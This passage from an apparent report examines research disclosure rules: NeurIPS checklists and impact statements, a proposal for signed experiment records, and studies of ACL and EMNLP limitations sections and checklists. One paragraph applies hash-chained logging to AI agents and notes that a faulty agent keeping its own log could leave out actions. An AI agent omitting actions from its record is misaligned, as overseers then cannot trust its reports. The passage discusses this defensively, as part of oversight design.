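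Authors are in a similar position to these advisers because they know the study better than their readers do and usually gain from a stronger claim. But they disclose different information. The estimators learned that their adviser had a motive to mislead them, so they knew to lower the recommendation but not by how much. A good limitations statement gives the direction and likely size of an error, so readers can correct for it. Boilerplate is closer to the warning in the experiment, because readers learn that they should be cautious but not about what. If the effect does carry over to research papers, it should be worst where the limitations are vague.

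Authors also face checks that the advisers, who were paid for a single task in a laboratory, did not. A reviewer can insist that authors weaken an exaggerated claim, and other researchers may later expose it.

The studies of published papers show no sign of licensing, in which disclosing limitations makes authors bolder, but none was designed to look for it. In the trial reports that Keserlioglu and colleagues examined, licensing should have reduced hedging outside the limitation sentences as the number of those sentences grew. Hedging there rose very slightly instead, from 2.01 to 2.05 hedges per 100 words. The industry-supported papers in the 2007 sample had fewer limitations and also fewer hedges, whereas licensing would lead papers with fewer limitations to make more cautious claims. Both comparisons are weak, because reviewers influenced the wording and because a paper can be full of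 hedges and still overstate its main result.

A direct test of licensing would randomly assign some authors to write a limitations section before their conclusions and others to write their conclusions without writing one first. Other researchers, unaware of the assignments, would then judge whether the conclusions went beyond the data. Until someone runs this test, licensing is a plausible risk of limitations sections, with stronger evidence from laboratory studies of advisers than from studies of authors. It is better established that most authors disclose limitations and then leave their conclusions unchanged.

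## NeurIPS: reproducibility checklist, impact statement and paper checklist

NeurIPS began requiring a checklist about methods in 2019 and added a free-form statement about the research's effects on society in 2020. In 2021 it replaced both with a broader checklist, still in use, that also asks about limitations.

Disclosures should be easier to check in machine learning than in medicine, because anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can often repeat the experiments. But reviewers have tight deadlines and no budget for rerunning experiments, so, like reviewers in medicine, they mostly take the authors' word.

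### The 2019 reproducibility checklist

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the first checklist, used at a conference that received 6,743 submissions and accepted about a fifth of them. Authors answered each of its 17 items with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment. Three items covered models and algorithms, such as whether the paper linked to its source code, and three covered theoretical claims, such as whether it gave a complete proof. The other 11 covered data and experiments, including the number of runs and the error bars, and none of the 17 covered limitations.

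Some items addressed known ways that machine-learning results can mislead. Most methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose before training. A team may spend weeks tuning its own method and hardly any time on the older method it claims to beat. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which the advantage of new methods often disappeared after a more thorough search of the settings. The checklist therefore included items on which range of settings authors had considered and how they had picked the best.

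Missing details also make results hard to repeat. In an earlier study that Pineau and colleagues describe, a researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. The gap suggests that many papers leave out details their authors know, though authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

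Most authors reported meeting the basic items, with 97% saying they had clearly described their mathematical setting, algorithm or model, and 89% saying they had described how they ran their experiments. Surprisingly, 36% of submissions answered that error bars were not applicable. Error bars show how much a result varies, for instance between runs from different random starting points, so they are relevant to nearly every experiment. Yet 87% of submissions claimed to clearly define the measures or statistics they reported, so at least 23% must have given both answers. Only 9% listed theory as their main subject, so a lack of experiments cannot explain most of the "not applicable" answers. This option let authors skip error bars without admitting it.

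Pineau and colleagues compared submissions' answers about code with what reviewers reported. About 40% of submissions claimed to supply code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of them. That leaves roughly 11% of all submissions claiming code that no reviewer reported seeing. Some reviewers may have overlooked a supplementary file, and some authors may have meant they would release code later, so the gap does not show that authors lied. But whether a paper comes with code is about the easiest item on the checklist to verify, and answers that require judgment, such as whether a description is "clear", could be less accurate.

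Reviewers made moderate use of the checklist and code. Of those asked, 34% said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Reviewers reported that code was available 5,298 times, that they had looked at it 2,255 times, and that they had found it useful 1,315 times. Those who found the checklist useful also gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues take as a sign that it benefits both reviewers and authors. Another possible explanation is that well-documented papers are better and have more informative checklists.

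For many checklist questions, answering "yes" was associated with a higher acceptance rate, but answering "no" was not for any question. The quality of the papers may partly explain this, but an author who saw those figures would have had a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases.

The share of accepted papers that came with code by the final version rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, when NeurIPS also began to expect, but not require, code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. This request seems to have had more effect than the ARRIVE request did at *PLOS ONE*, perhaps because anyone can see whether a paper links to code. But code sharing was already becoming more common. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% the same year by encouraging authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive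 evidence that the program improved the papers, and they list the accuracy of authors' checklist answers as an open question.

### The impact statement, required and then optional

The 2020 broader impact statement concerned possible harms to society instead of flaws in the study. It is still useful evidence about requiring candor, because authors had to discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their own work in free prose. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and authors whose work was theoretical could write that it did not apply. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

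Most authors seem to have put little time into the impact statement. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed reviewers had not considered it at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "I expect these statements to become pro forma with time", because authors could consult earlier papers for inspiration. The sample was small and recruited online, so it may not represent everyone who wrote the more than 9,000 submissions.

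In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, close to the 191 words in the example NeurIPS provided, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, had 4,337 words.

In about 10% of papers, authors effectively opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement did not apply. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. The other three quarters of theory papers included at least some discussion, even though the instructions made it easy to opt out.

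Authors tended to emphasize benefits. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation", the figures were 1.3 and 0.6. Counting words is a crude method, since "we foresee no negative impacts" adds to the negative count, but *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found the same tendency in a closer reading of 300 statements. Some discussed only benefits, and others described benefits at length and added a short caveat near the end. One paper on reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, closed with the boilerplate warning that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

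For theoretical papers, the official NeurIPS guidance allowed authors to write, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and several impact statements consisted of little more than that sentence. Journals and conferences that supply model wording for a disclosure should expect some authors to copy it.

Other statements were specific. One paper on predicting disease risk from genes explained that such predictions are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies recruited them, and that this could widen health disparities.

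Nanayakkara and colleagues did not calculate what share of statements were vague, but some of their counts suggest that specificity was mixed. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, often by naming only a broad field such as healthcare. Around 10% mentioned when effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate from long-term effects. Still, the requirement led authors to discuss a subject they would otherwise have ignored. An earlier study cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues had found that influential machine-learning papers almost never openly considered benefits or harms to society.

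In 2021 NeurIPS made the impact statement optional and asked authors to focus on negative effects. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of that year's papers, or 32.9%. The year before, about 90% had attempted one. Removing the requirement probably caused most of this drop, but the discussion also now counted toward the page limit. Although NeurIPS had raised that limit from eight pages to nine, authors could use the extra page for more results.

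We might expect the authors who still wrote a statement to be the ones who cared most about it. Their statements were no longer than before, with a median of 113 words in the main text, compared with 136 in 2020. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them closely:

| What the 2021 statements contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Positive effects, despite the request to focus on negative ones | 36% |
| Harm from using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | 18% |
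| Harm from malicious users | 14% |
| A proposed way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| A claim that theoretical work has no societal impact | 8% |
| A step the authors had already taken to reduce the harm | 2% |

Authors often passed responsibility to others by telling practitioners to take care, pointing out that other papers in their subfield had the same problems, or leaving the matter to future research. Only five of the 231 papers acted on the harm they described. One warned that training large models uses a lot of energy and presented a more efficient algorithm as a remedy.

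NeurIPS also let reviewers refer papers to ethics reviewers, who could demand more from authors. Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and authors were generally willing to adopt at least some suggestions. One team agreed to stop using an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. This was a more substantial change than most impact statements produced, and it followed a specific request from someone who had read the paper. However, the conference checked that authors had made the promised changes only in the rare cases where acceptance depended on them.

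### The paper checklist

The chairs of the 2021 conference explain their new approach in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Authors had told the conference that they wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The new checklist covered limitations, reproducibility, ethics and negative effects on society. Its stated aim was to get authors to think about these issues and preferably address them, but "at least document" them. The chairs built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see the questions before they finished writing.

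The requirements have since become stricter:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question on limitations | "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" | "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" |
| Explanation of each answer | Optional | One or two sentences, even for "N/A" |
| Publication with the paper | Encouraged | Required |

Under the 2026 template from NeurIPS, the conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each question. A "Yes" should come with a pointer to the relevant part of the paper. A "No" is acceptable with a good reason, and the template gives the example that calculating error bars would have taken too much computing power. (The NeurIPS guidelines online were still calling the explanation optional in April 2026.)

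These options fit the question on limitations poorly. "N/A" means that the paper has no limitations, which is hardly ever true. "No" means that it has limitations but does not discuss them, an admission few authors would want to publish beside their paper. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to answer "Yes", and a single sentence about limitations anywhere in the paper is enough to make that answer true.

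The guidelines printed below the question are much more demanding. Authors should name their strong assumptions, consider what would happen if those were false, and say whether they tested the method on only a few datasets or with only a few runs. The guidelines also recommend a separate limitations section. Following this advice leads authors to write something specific, but they can truthfully answer "Yes" without following it.

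Another question asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. This question may do more to connect limitations with conclusions. The guidelines say both parts should include important limitations, and warn that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably. Puhan and colleagues similarly proposed putting the main limitations in the abstract and adjusting the conclusion to fit. But authors judge the accuracy of their own claims, and those who overstate a result may well believe what they wrote.

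Suppose a team invents a training method, runs it from ten random starting points on three sets of images, and reports only the best run. It answers "Yes" on limitations and points to a sentence stating that it tested the method only on images. It answers "No" on error bars because further runs would have taken too much computing power. The limitations answer is true and the template allows the reason given for omitting error bars, but the team already had the ten runs it needed to calculate them. A separate item on computing resources covers whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, including on failed experiments left out of the paper. An honest answer would hint to readers that there were other runs, but if the team answered dishonestly, they couldn't tell it apart from a team that had run the method only once.

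### Rewarding candor

NeurIPS tries to counter the fear that admitting limitations will hurt a paper's chances. The template tells authors that it would be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper didn't acknowledge, and promises that the conference will instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". The reviewers' handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) says authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. NeurIPS also judges a paper's quality partly by whether its authors are "careful and honest" about its strengths and weaknesses.

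This is more encouragement than authors get from most of the medical journals discussed earlier, and it directly addresses the problem that Puhan and colleagues identified. The instruction is difficult for reviewers to follow, though, because even if they don't mark a paper down for disclosing a flaw, they still have to judge the flaw. In its six-point scale for the overall score, the handbook gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. If the team above admitted that its method usually performs worse than in the reported run, a fair reviewer should lower the score, because the result is weaker than it first appeared. The instruction therefore helps authors most with flaws that reviewers would have noticed anyway, and authors can still benefit from staying silent about flaws that only they know about.

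The review form also makes it easy to approve a weak limitations section. It asks whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations of their work, and a satisfied reviewer can just enter "yes". Otherwise, the reviewer should suggest improvements and consider whether critical points are missing. The template says reviewers will be asked to take the checklist into account, but the handbook tells them only to "feel free" to use it. NeurIPS thus strictly requires papers to include the checklist, but lets busy reviewers decide how closely to check the answers.

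### Whether the answers are true

None of the evaluations described here compares the published answers on the current checklist with the papers, so they do not measure whether the checklist, one of the best-known requirements for candor in AI research, has made papers more complete or more accurate. The 2019 figures on code come closest, but they cover only one item on an earlier checklist.

Such a comparison is feasible because NeurIPS requires the answers to be published. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers, hide the checklists, and have two people answer the same questions from the text alone. Comparing their answers with the authors' would show how often a "Yes" lacks support in the paper. Researchers could also estimate the paper checklist's effect with an interrupted time series, but they would have to account for the earlier checklist and the impact statement, both of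 which NeurIPS introduced shortly before.

Judging the answers would not always be simple. In one of the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues examined, the reviewer objected to a paper that used data from monkeys and whose authors had answered "N/A" on review-board approval. The checklist's question concerns boards that oversee research on people, so the authors may have answered correctly. The reviewer's underlying complaint, that the paper included too little about how the animals were treated, was reasonable either way.

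Comparing checklist answers with the paper's text would still miss the team that hid nine of its ten runs. The AI assistant that NeurIPS tested in 2024 would miss it too, because it helped authors make this same comparison. Penalties for false answers would help only if someone could detect the false answers. Language-processing conferences threaten such penalties, and a misleading checklist can lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*.

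### A proposal for signed records of experiments

Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that no checklist can solve this problem. An author who invented every number in a paper could still answer "Yes" to every question. In their words, the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". It may not verify intention either, since a dishonest author can misstate that too.

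They find similar gaps in other safeguards. Some conferences invite authors to submit their code so that volunteers can test it, a process called artifact evaluation. This shows that the code runs, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. It may not even lead to more working code. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences, in which about 18% came with code that worked. Introducing evaluation committees had made no statistically significant difference.

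Their evidence against checklists is thinner. They cite a survey of 400 AI papers, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce the work, and conclude that voluntary disclosure is not enough. But that survey appeared in 2018, before NeurIPS had a checklist, so it shows the problem checklists were meant to fix, not whether they fixed it. The argument that a form cannot detect fabrication holds without this evidence, but how useful a remedy would be also depends on how often researchers fabricate results rather than forget details or choose the best run.

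Keita and Homan want conferences to require a record of each experiment that authors cannot change afterward. They have built a tool for this called K-Veritas, which works roughly as follows:

1. The author starts the experiment through the tool, by adding a short prefix to the usual command.
2. While the experiment runs, the tool records the program's output, takes fingerprints of the code files, and measures the use of the processor, memory and graphics card every second.
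3. At the end, it condenses the whole record into a single fingerprint of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing one digit anywhere in the record would produce a different hash.
4. An independent server signs the hash with a secret key that the author never has. The server does not see the data or the results.
5. Anyone can later check the record against the signature.

They express the guarantee as a limit on the probability of a successful forgery:

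Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

R is the tool's record of the actual run, R\* is the record the author submits, and σ\* is the signature submitted with it. The left side is the probability that a record that differs from R passes the check. This is at most the probability of forging a signature (ε_sig) plus the probability of finding two records with the same hash (ε_hash), both of which are practically zero.

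This guarantee protects the record after the tool has made it, but does not ensure that the record describes a genuine experiment. K-Veritas reads the results from whatever the program prints, so a program could keep a graphics card busy for two hours and then print an accuracy that its author chose in advance. Keita and Homan reply that such an author "does most of the work of real research", which seems too optimistic, because computing time is often easier to get than a good result. A better defense is that the record is tied to the code, so a reader who can inspect the code might spot the trick. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an author who controls the computer's operating system could also feed the tool false measurements.

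The proposal would do more about selective reporting. The server registers every run made through the tool, including failed and interrupted ones, and the final report gives the total. If the team in the example had used K-Veritas throughout, readers would see that it made ten runs and reported one result. The team could still hide the first nine runs by doing them without the tool. Keita and Homan suggest combining signed records with preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see any results.

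One of the 43 records in the tool's public registry covers a run that lasted 1.8 seconds, and the report includes the caveat that this was too short for the measurements to indicate whether real computation had taken place.

The burden would fall mostly on whoever ran the system. Authors would have to add a prefix to their commands, and Keita and Homan compare this effort to using ordinary logging software but do not measure it. Conferences would need an organization to store records, protect the signing keys and undergo audits. Anyone who stole a key could certify anything. A single server would also give its operator considerable power over which results count as legitimate, so Keita and Homan propose an independent nonprofit and, eventually, several competing services. Companies that want to keep their hardware secret could submit a reduced record with only the final results, times, software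 versions and random seeds.

Keita and Homan envisage that records would be voluntary at first, then expected by conferences, and finally required for all papers with experiments, with conferences possibly rejecting papers that lack one. They estimate that this would take three to eight years. They are promoting their own tool, and they have not tested whether it reduces misreporting or whether reviewers would read the records. In 2019, reviewers looked at the code for fewer than half of the submissions they knew included it, which suggests that many would not read the records either.

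A signed record would also fail to address most limitations. It could show that a reported accuracy came from a real run, but not that the test was fair, that the older method had been tuned properly, or that the result applies to other data. Keita and Homan agree that an experiment can be poor even when its numbers are genuine. Authors would still have to explain the experiment's weaknesses in words.

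The same method can record the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and sending messages. Before the session, someone specifies which kinds of action the record must include. The tool then writes an entry for each such action before the action takes effect. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

Here eⱼ is the entry for action j, ℓⱼ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. Deleting, inserting or changing an entry alters every later hash, so a checker can find where the tampering began. Keita and Homan insist that the recording must happen outside the agent. Telling the agent to keep its own log would not be enough, because a faulty agent could leave out an action.

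## NLP conferences: a mandatory limitations section and a published checklist

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, from translation to chatbots. Its main conferences are the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Both require a limitations section in every paper and a completed checklist from its authors, and EMNLP began publishing the checklist answers in 2025. Because the limitations rule has a known starting date, researchers can compare papers from before and after it.

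### The limitations rule

EMNLP introduced a mandatory limitations section in its 2022 call for papers, ACL's *Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing EMNLP 2022*. Authors had to put a section titled "Limitations" after the conclusion, and the conference would automatically reject papers without one. The section did not count toward the page limit. ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) list the requirement among that year's innovations. The ACL conference adopted the rule in 2023, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for both conferences, adopted it from its December 2023 cycle.

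The rule sets the section's title and position but lets authors choose which limitations to discuss. The main restriction in ACL Rolling Review's submission instructions is that the section may not contain new experiments, figures or analysis. This stops authors from using the extra space for material that did not fit into the paper's eight pages, but it also discourages them from estimating how much a flaw matters. The better statement for the invented depression trial recalculated the drug's benefit under a different assumption about the missing patients, which a strict editor might call new analysis. An NLP author would have to fit such a calculation into the main text.

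Like NeurIPS, the NLP conferences try to protect authors who disclose limitations. ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines warn against simply copying a paper's stated limitations into the reasons to reject it. A reviewer who thinks a disclosed limitation invalidates the work has to explain why. The guidelines also tell reviewers to look for claims that go beyond the evidence, such as a conclusion about "reasoning" based on a few question-answering tests. If reviewers follow that instruction, it could do more than the limitations section to connect a paper's limitations with its conclusions.

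### What 16,067 limitations sections contain

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analyzed the limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. People could not have read them all, so language models did most of the sorting:

1. One model split each section into short units, usually a sentence or clause.
2. A stronger model assigned the units to categories from a list or proposed new categories. The list started with 18 kinds of limitation and seven kinds of other content, such as plans for future work.
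3. The stronger model grouped its proposals and recommended what to do with each group, and the researchers decided which categories to add.
4. The researchers repeated this for 2020–2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They ended with 40 kinds of limitation and ten kinds of other content.

To test the stronger model, the researchers labeled 150 sections themselves. The model scored 0.80 against their agreed labels, where 1 means no missed or false labels, and it disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.64 for limits of scope but only 0.34 for constraints of method, the two most common kinds of limitation. Trends in constraints of method are therefore less certain.

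Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section. The share was 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, 95 lacked the section, and the researchers found no discussion of limitations anywhere in 45 of those. Papers without the section were supposed to be rejected automatically, but evidently this was not always enforced at first.

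These figures probably overstate the increase in disclosure, because the study counted only sections with a limitations heading. Authors could always discuss limitations elsewhere in a paper, as Ioannidis found in medicine.

Limitations sections became mandatory with EMNLP 2022 and ACL 2023. The next table shows their median length and the average number of different kinds of limitation in each.

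| Year | ACL: words | ACL: kinds | EMNLP: words | EMNLP: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 142 | 1.6 | 153 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 191 | 2.4 | 151 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 172 | 2.5 | 138 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 138 | 2.9 | 146 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 139 | 2.9 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 139 | 2.9 | 139 | 3.0 |

Authors have unlimited space for this section, but its typical length has settled at about 140 words. Divided among three kinds of limitation, that is fewer than 50 words each, and some of those go to other content. The better statement for the depression trial took 75 words to describe one flaw. Thaeprasit and colleagues describe the newer sections as concise and multifaceted, but naming several limitations briefly is also a quick way to satisfy the rule.

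The rule may not have caused authors to report more kinds of limitation. The average at ACL had already reached 2.4 in 2021, when the section was voluntary. The later rise from 2.5 to 2.9 came just after the researchers added 19 kinds of limitation to their list, which gave the model more kinds to find.

The most common limitations are not the ones that would cast doubt on a paper's results:

| What authors disclosed | Share of sections |
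|---|---|
| A limit of scope, such as testing only English | 63% |
| A constraint built into the method | 40% |
| A need for a lot of computing power or memory | 20% |
| Doubt about whether the method works on other kinds of data | 15% |
| A weakness in the evaluation, such as a small test or an unfair comparison | 6% |
| Reliance on automatic scores that may not match human judgment | 4% |
| Possible presence of the test questions in the model's training data | 2% |

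Needing expensive hardware may make a method inconvenient, but it doesn't invalidate the reported result. However, a model's score may mean very little if the test questions were in its training data. Clarke and colleagues found a similar order in psychology.

Some of these flaws may be rare because they apply to few papers, and the list splits evaluation weaknesses among several narrow categories. Still, 2% seems low for contaminated test data. Many companies keep their language models' training data secret, so researchers who test those models often cannot rule out contamination.

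### Whether the rule produced boilerplate

The share of limitations sections that reported a limit of scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. The share that reported a limit of method peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply. Limits of scope became the more common of the two almost exactly at EMNLP 2022, when the section became mandatory. This could mean that authors who now had to write something chose the safest limitation to admit.

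Thaeprasit and colleagues note that researchers adopted large language models at about the same time, so they do not conclude that the rule caused the change. A team that tests a few models out of dozens, and cannot afford the largest, has a real limit of scope to report. The share of limitations sections that mentioned the size or choice of models rose from 1% in 2020 to 11% in 2022 and 18% in 2024.

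Large language models probably explain only part of the shift. In 2025, at least 47% of sections reported a limit of scope other than the size or choice of models. Mentions of limited language coverage rose from zero to 13% between 2020 and 2022, which Thaeprasit and colleagues attribute to criticism of the field's focus on English. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because the final versions of EMNLP 2022 papers were due on October 21, almost six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Many researchers were already using earlier large models, however.

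The switch at EMNLP 2022 fits better with a change in who was writing limitations sections. Before the rule, the sections were voluntary, and those who wrote them may have been unusually candid or used methods with unusually obvious constraints. At EMNLP 2022, nearly everyone else wrote one too, so the averages could have moved sharply even if no author had changed how they wrote. The figures for 2020 and 2021 rest on only about 77 and 88 papers, which gives the 30% a margin of error of about ten points, but chance cannot explain a rise to 65%.

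The fall in constraints of method may also be partly an artifact of changes to the categories. After the papers from 2020 to 2022 had been sorted, the researchers added narrower categories, which the model could then use for statements it might previously have counted as constraints of method. They also broadened the definition of constraints of method at that point, which would have had the opposite effect. Neither change can explain why scope overtook method at EMNLP 2022, because the model sorted all the papers up to and including that conference with the same list of categories.

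Researchers could separate these explanations by following authors who wrote limitations sections before the rule required them. If those authors' later sections also shifted toward limits of scope, the arrival of reluctant authors would not fully explain the trend. If their sections changed little, the new authors would be the more likely cause.

Papers on very different subjects also disclose similar limitations, which may be another sign of boilerplate. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on all 40 kinds of limitation and found a significant difference from the field's average in only 32 of the 1,160 combinations. They call this "field-wide homogeneity", but the test doesn't support so strong a claim. The average area had about 230 papers, so a limitation that 2% of papers report would appear in about five of them. After a strict correction for 1,160 tests, the test could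 miss an area where ten papers reported it.

The significant differences mostly make sense. Papers on human-centered NLP reported societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as expected, and papers on machine translation reported reliance on automatic scores 2.8 times as often. Grouping the research areas by the limitations they reported gave better evidence of uniformity, because about 88% of papers fell into one group that closely resembled the whole field. Authors at large companies also disclosed much the same limitations as other authors. The only significant difference was that 57% of their papers reported a limit of scope, compared with 64% of papers with no large company involved.

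New authors may be copying the limitations sections they read, which could spread a standard way of writing them. In *Please follow the rules for ARR/ACL papers*, Reiter (2026) complains that authors widely ignore the conferences' rules on legible figures, partly because newcomers imitate published papers that break them. Reiter does not discuss limitations sections.

Limitations sections could all cover the same topics without being boilerplate. "We tested only models with fewer than eight billion parameters" and "our findings may not generalize to other models" both count as limits of scope, but only the first tells readers something about the particular study. Thaeprasit and colleagues measured what the sections are about, not how specific they are, so their results are consistent with widespread boilerplate but cannot confirm it. In a direct test, readers would try to match a limitations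 section to its paper among several from the same research area, which they could not do if the section were boilerplate.

### Future work and good results next to limitations

Authors often put something reassuring next to a limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues counted how often each other kind of content came directly before or after a limitation, and compared that with what they would expect if the same statements were in random order.

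| Content next to a limitation | Observed | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after: future work | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Directly after: a justification for the limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Directly after: a step the authors took to reduce the problem | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Directly before: strong results | 17.5% | 11.8% |

The differences are modest but too large to be chance. The clearest one appears where authors admitted that their method did worse than an alternative, or barely better. A statement of strong results came directly before 23% of these admissions, compared with 9% in random order. Thaeprasit and colleagues note that order alone cannot show whether authors meant to soften anything.

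When authors suspect that test questions leaked into the training data, readers benefit from knowing what they did about it. Authors described such a step after this admission about twice as often as expected if the order were random. Mentions of future work are less helpful, because a plan to test more languages doesn't tell readers how far to trust the present result. About 75% of all sections mentioned future work and about 29% mentioned strong results, but only 15% described a step the authors had taken to reduce a problem.

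Only 5% of sections warned readers not to overinterpret the results or use the system too early. This is the closest the study comes to measuring consequence, the highest of the five levels of disclosure. Authors may also have put such warnings in their conclusions, which the study did not cover.

A few limitations sections stated no limitation. The model found 90 of these in 2025, or 1.4% of that year's papers. When the researchers read them, they found sections that disclosed limitations only as plans, along the lines of "Expanding beyond A and B remains an area for future exploration," which leaves the reader to infer that the study covered only A and B. A section like this still satisfies a rule that checks for the heading.

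### The first checklist, from 2020 and 2021

The NLP conferences began using a checklist at EMNLP 2020, two years before the limitations rule. Its items covered code, data and experiments, and many matched the 2019 NeurIPS checklist. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item, but did not have to add the missing information to the paper. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

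Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. (Smith and Dodge had helped to design the checklist.) As a pre-checklist baseline, they used an earlier study that had checked 50 EMNLP 2018 papers by hand for ten of the same items. Accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 reported eight of the ten more often.

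This comparison probably exaggerates the gains, because it uses researchers' findings for the older papers but authors' own claims for the newer ones. For example, authors claimed to link to code in about 46% of the NLP submissions. If false claims were as common as the 2019 NeurIPS figures suggest, the true share would be about 33%.

Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting stagnated after the initial increase, though their data cover only about a year. The share of authors giving a particular answer typically differed by only about two percentage points between conferences.

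Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, except for the 664 papers, about 6% of the total, with only "yes" answers. Their acceptance rates were three to ten percentage points below each conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors did not answer truthfully, since giving the same answer to every question is the closest an author can get to skipping a compulsory form. They also take the low acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers and not the checklists.

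Part of the gap has a more innocent explanation. One item asked whether authors had described how they collected any new data, and authors without new data should have answered "not applicable". Authors who answered "yes" to every item were therefore claiming to have new data, and papers with new data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than the rest.

Authors may also have found it easier to admit omissions because their answers were private. In about 650 submissions with new data, authors answered that they had not described how they collected it. Magnusson and colleagues nevertheless recommended publishing the answers, to make authors more accountable and to help readers find information in the paper.

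### The published answers from EMNLP 2025

The current form, the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, combines questions about reproducibility with questions about ethics and risks, and is partly modeled on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It has five general questions and 18 detailed ones. For example, authors who say they ran experiments must then say whether they reported the computing power they used and how they chose their settings. Authors should cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and give a reason if they answer "no", but they don't need to do either for "N/A".

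One checklist question is whether the paper reports error bars or similar statistics, and whether readers can tell if a result is the best run, the average or a single run. The second part directly addresses selective reporting. But a "no" could refer to either part, so the invented team that hid nine of its ten runs could answer "no" without revealing them.

Since December 2024, a badly completed checklist can be grounds for rejection without review. Common faults listed by ACL Rolling Review include answering "yes" to everything and omitting section numbers or reasons. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced that EMNLP would publish accepted papers' checklist answers as appendices, which might encourage authors to think more carefully.

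Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 73,922 checklist answers from the 3,214 accepted papers. Of these, 1,809 were in the main program and 1,405 in Findings, a companion publication whose papers usually have a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation. A language model extracted the answers, and a manual check of 71 checklists found three errors.

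#### Reasons for answering "no"

Main-program authors gave 2,074 "no" answers that required a reason. Jinnath and Zhao classify 44.9% of the reasons as inadequate because they were blank or had ten words or fewer. The rate in Findings was almost the same.

The 213 blank explanations, about one in ten, are clear failures, but length is a poor way to judge the others. Jinnath and Zhao's own example of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail their length test. Their example of an adequate reason passes with 16 words but may be wrong. It says that licensing doesn't apply because the team neither used nor released datasets or models. But the analysis included only authors who had already said they used or created code, datasets or models, so this team presumably used code, which also has a license.

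Short reasons were especially common for the question on whether authors had described their use of AI assistants, where 44% of reasons were short but only 3% were blank. Someone who used a tool only to correct grammar can say so in a few words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word reason can be adequate and suggest that future work have people read the answers.

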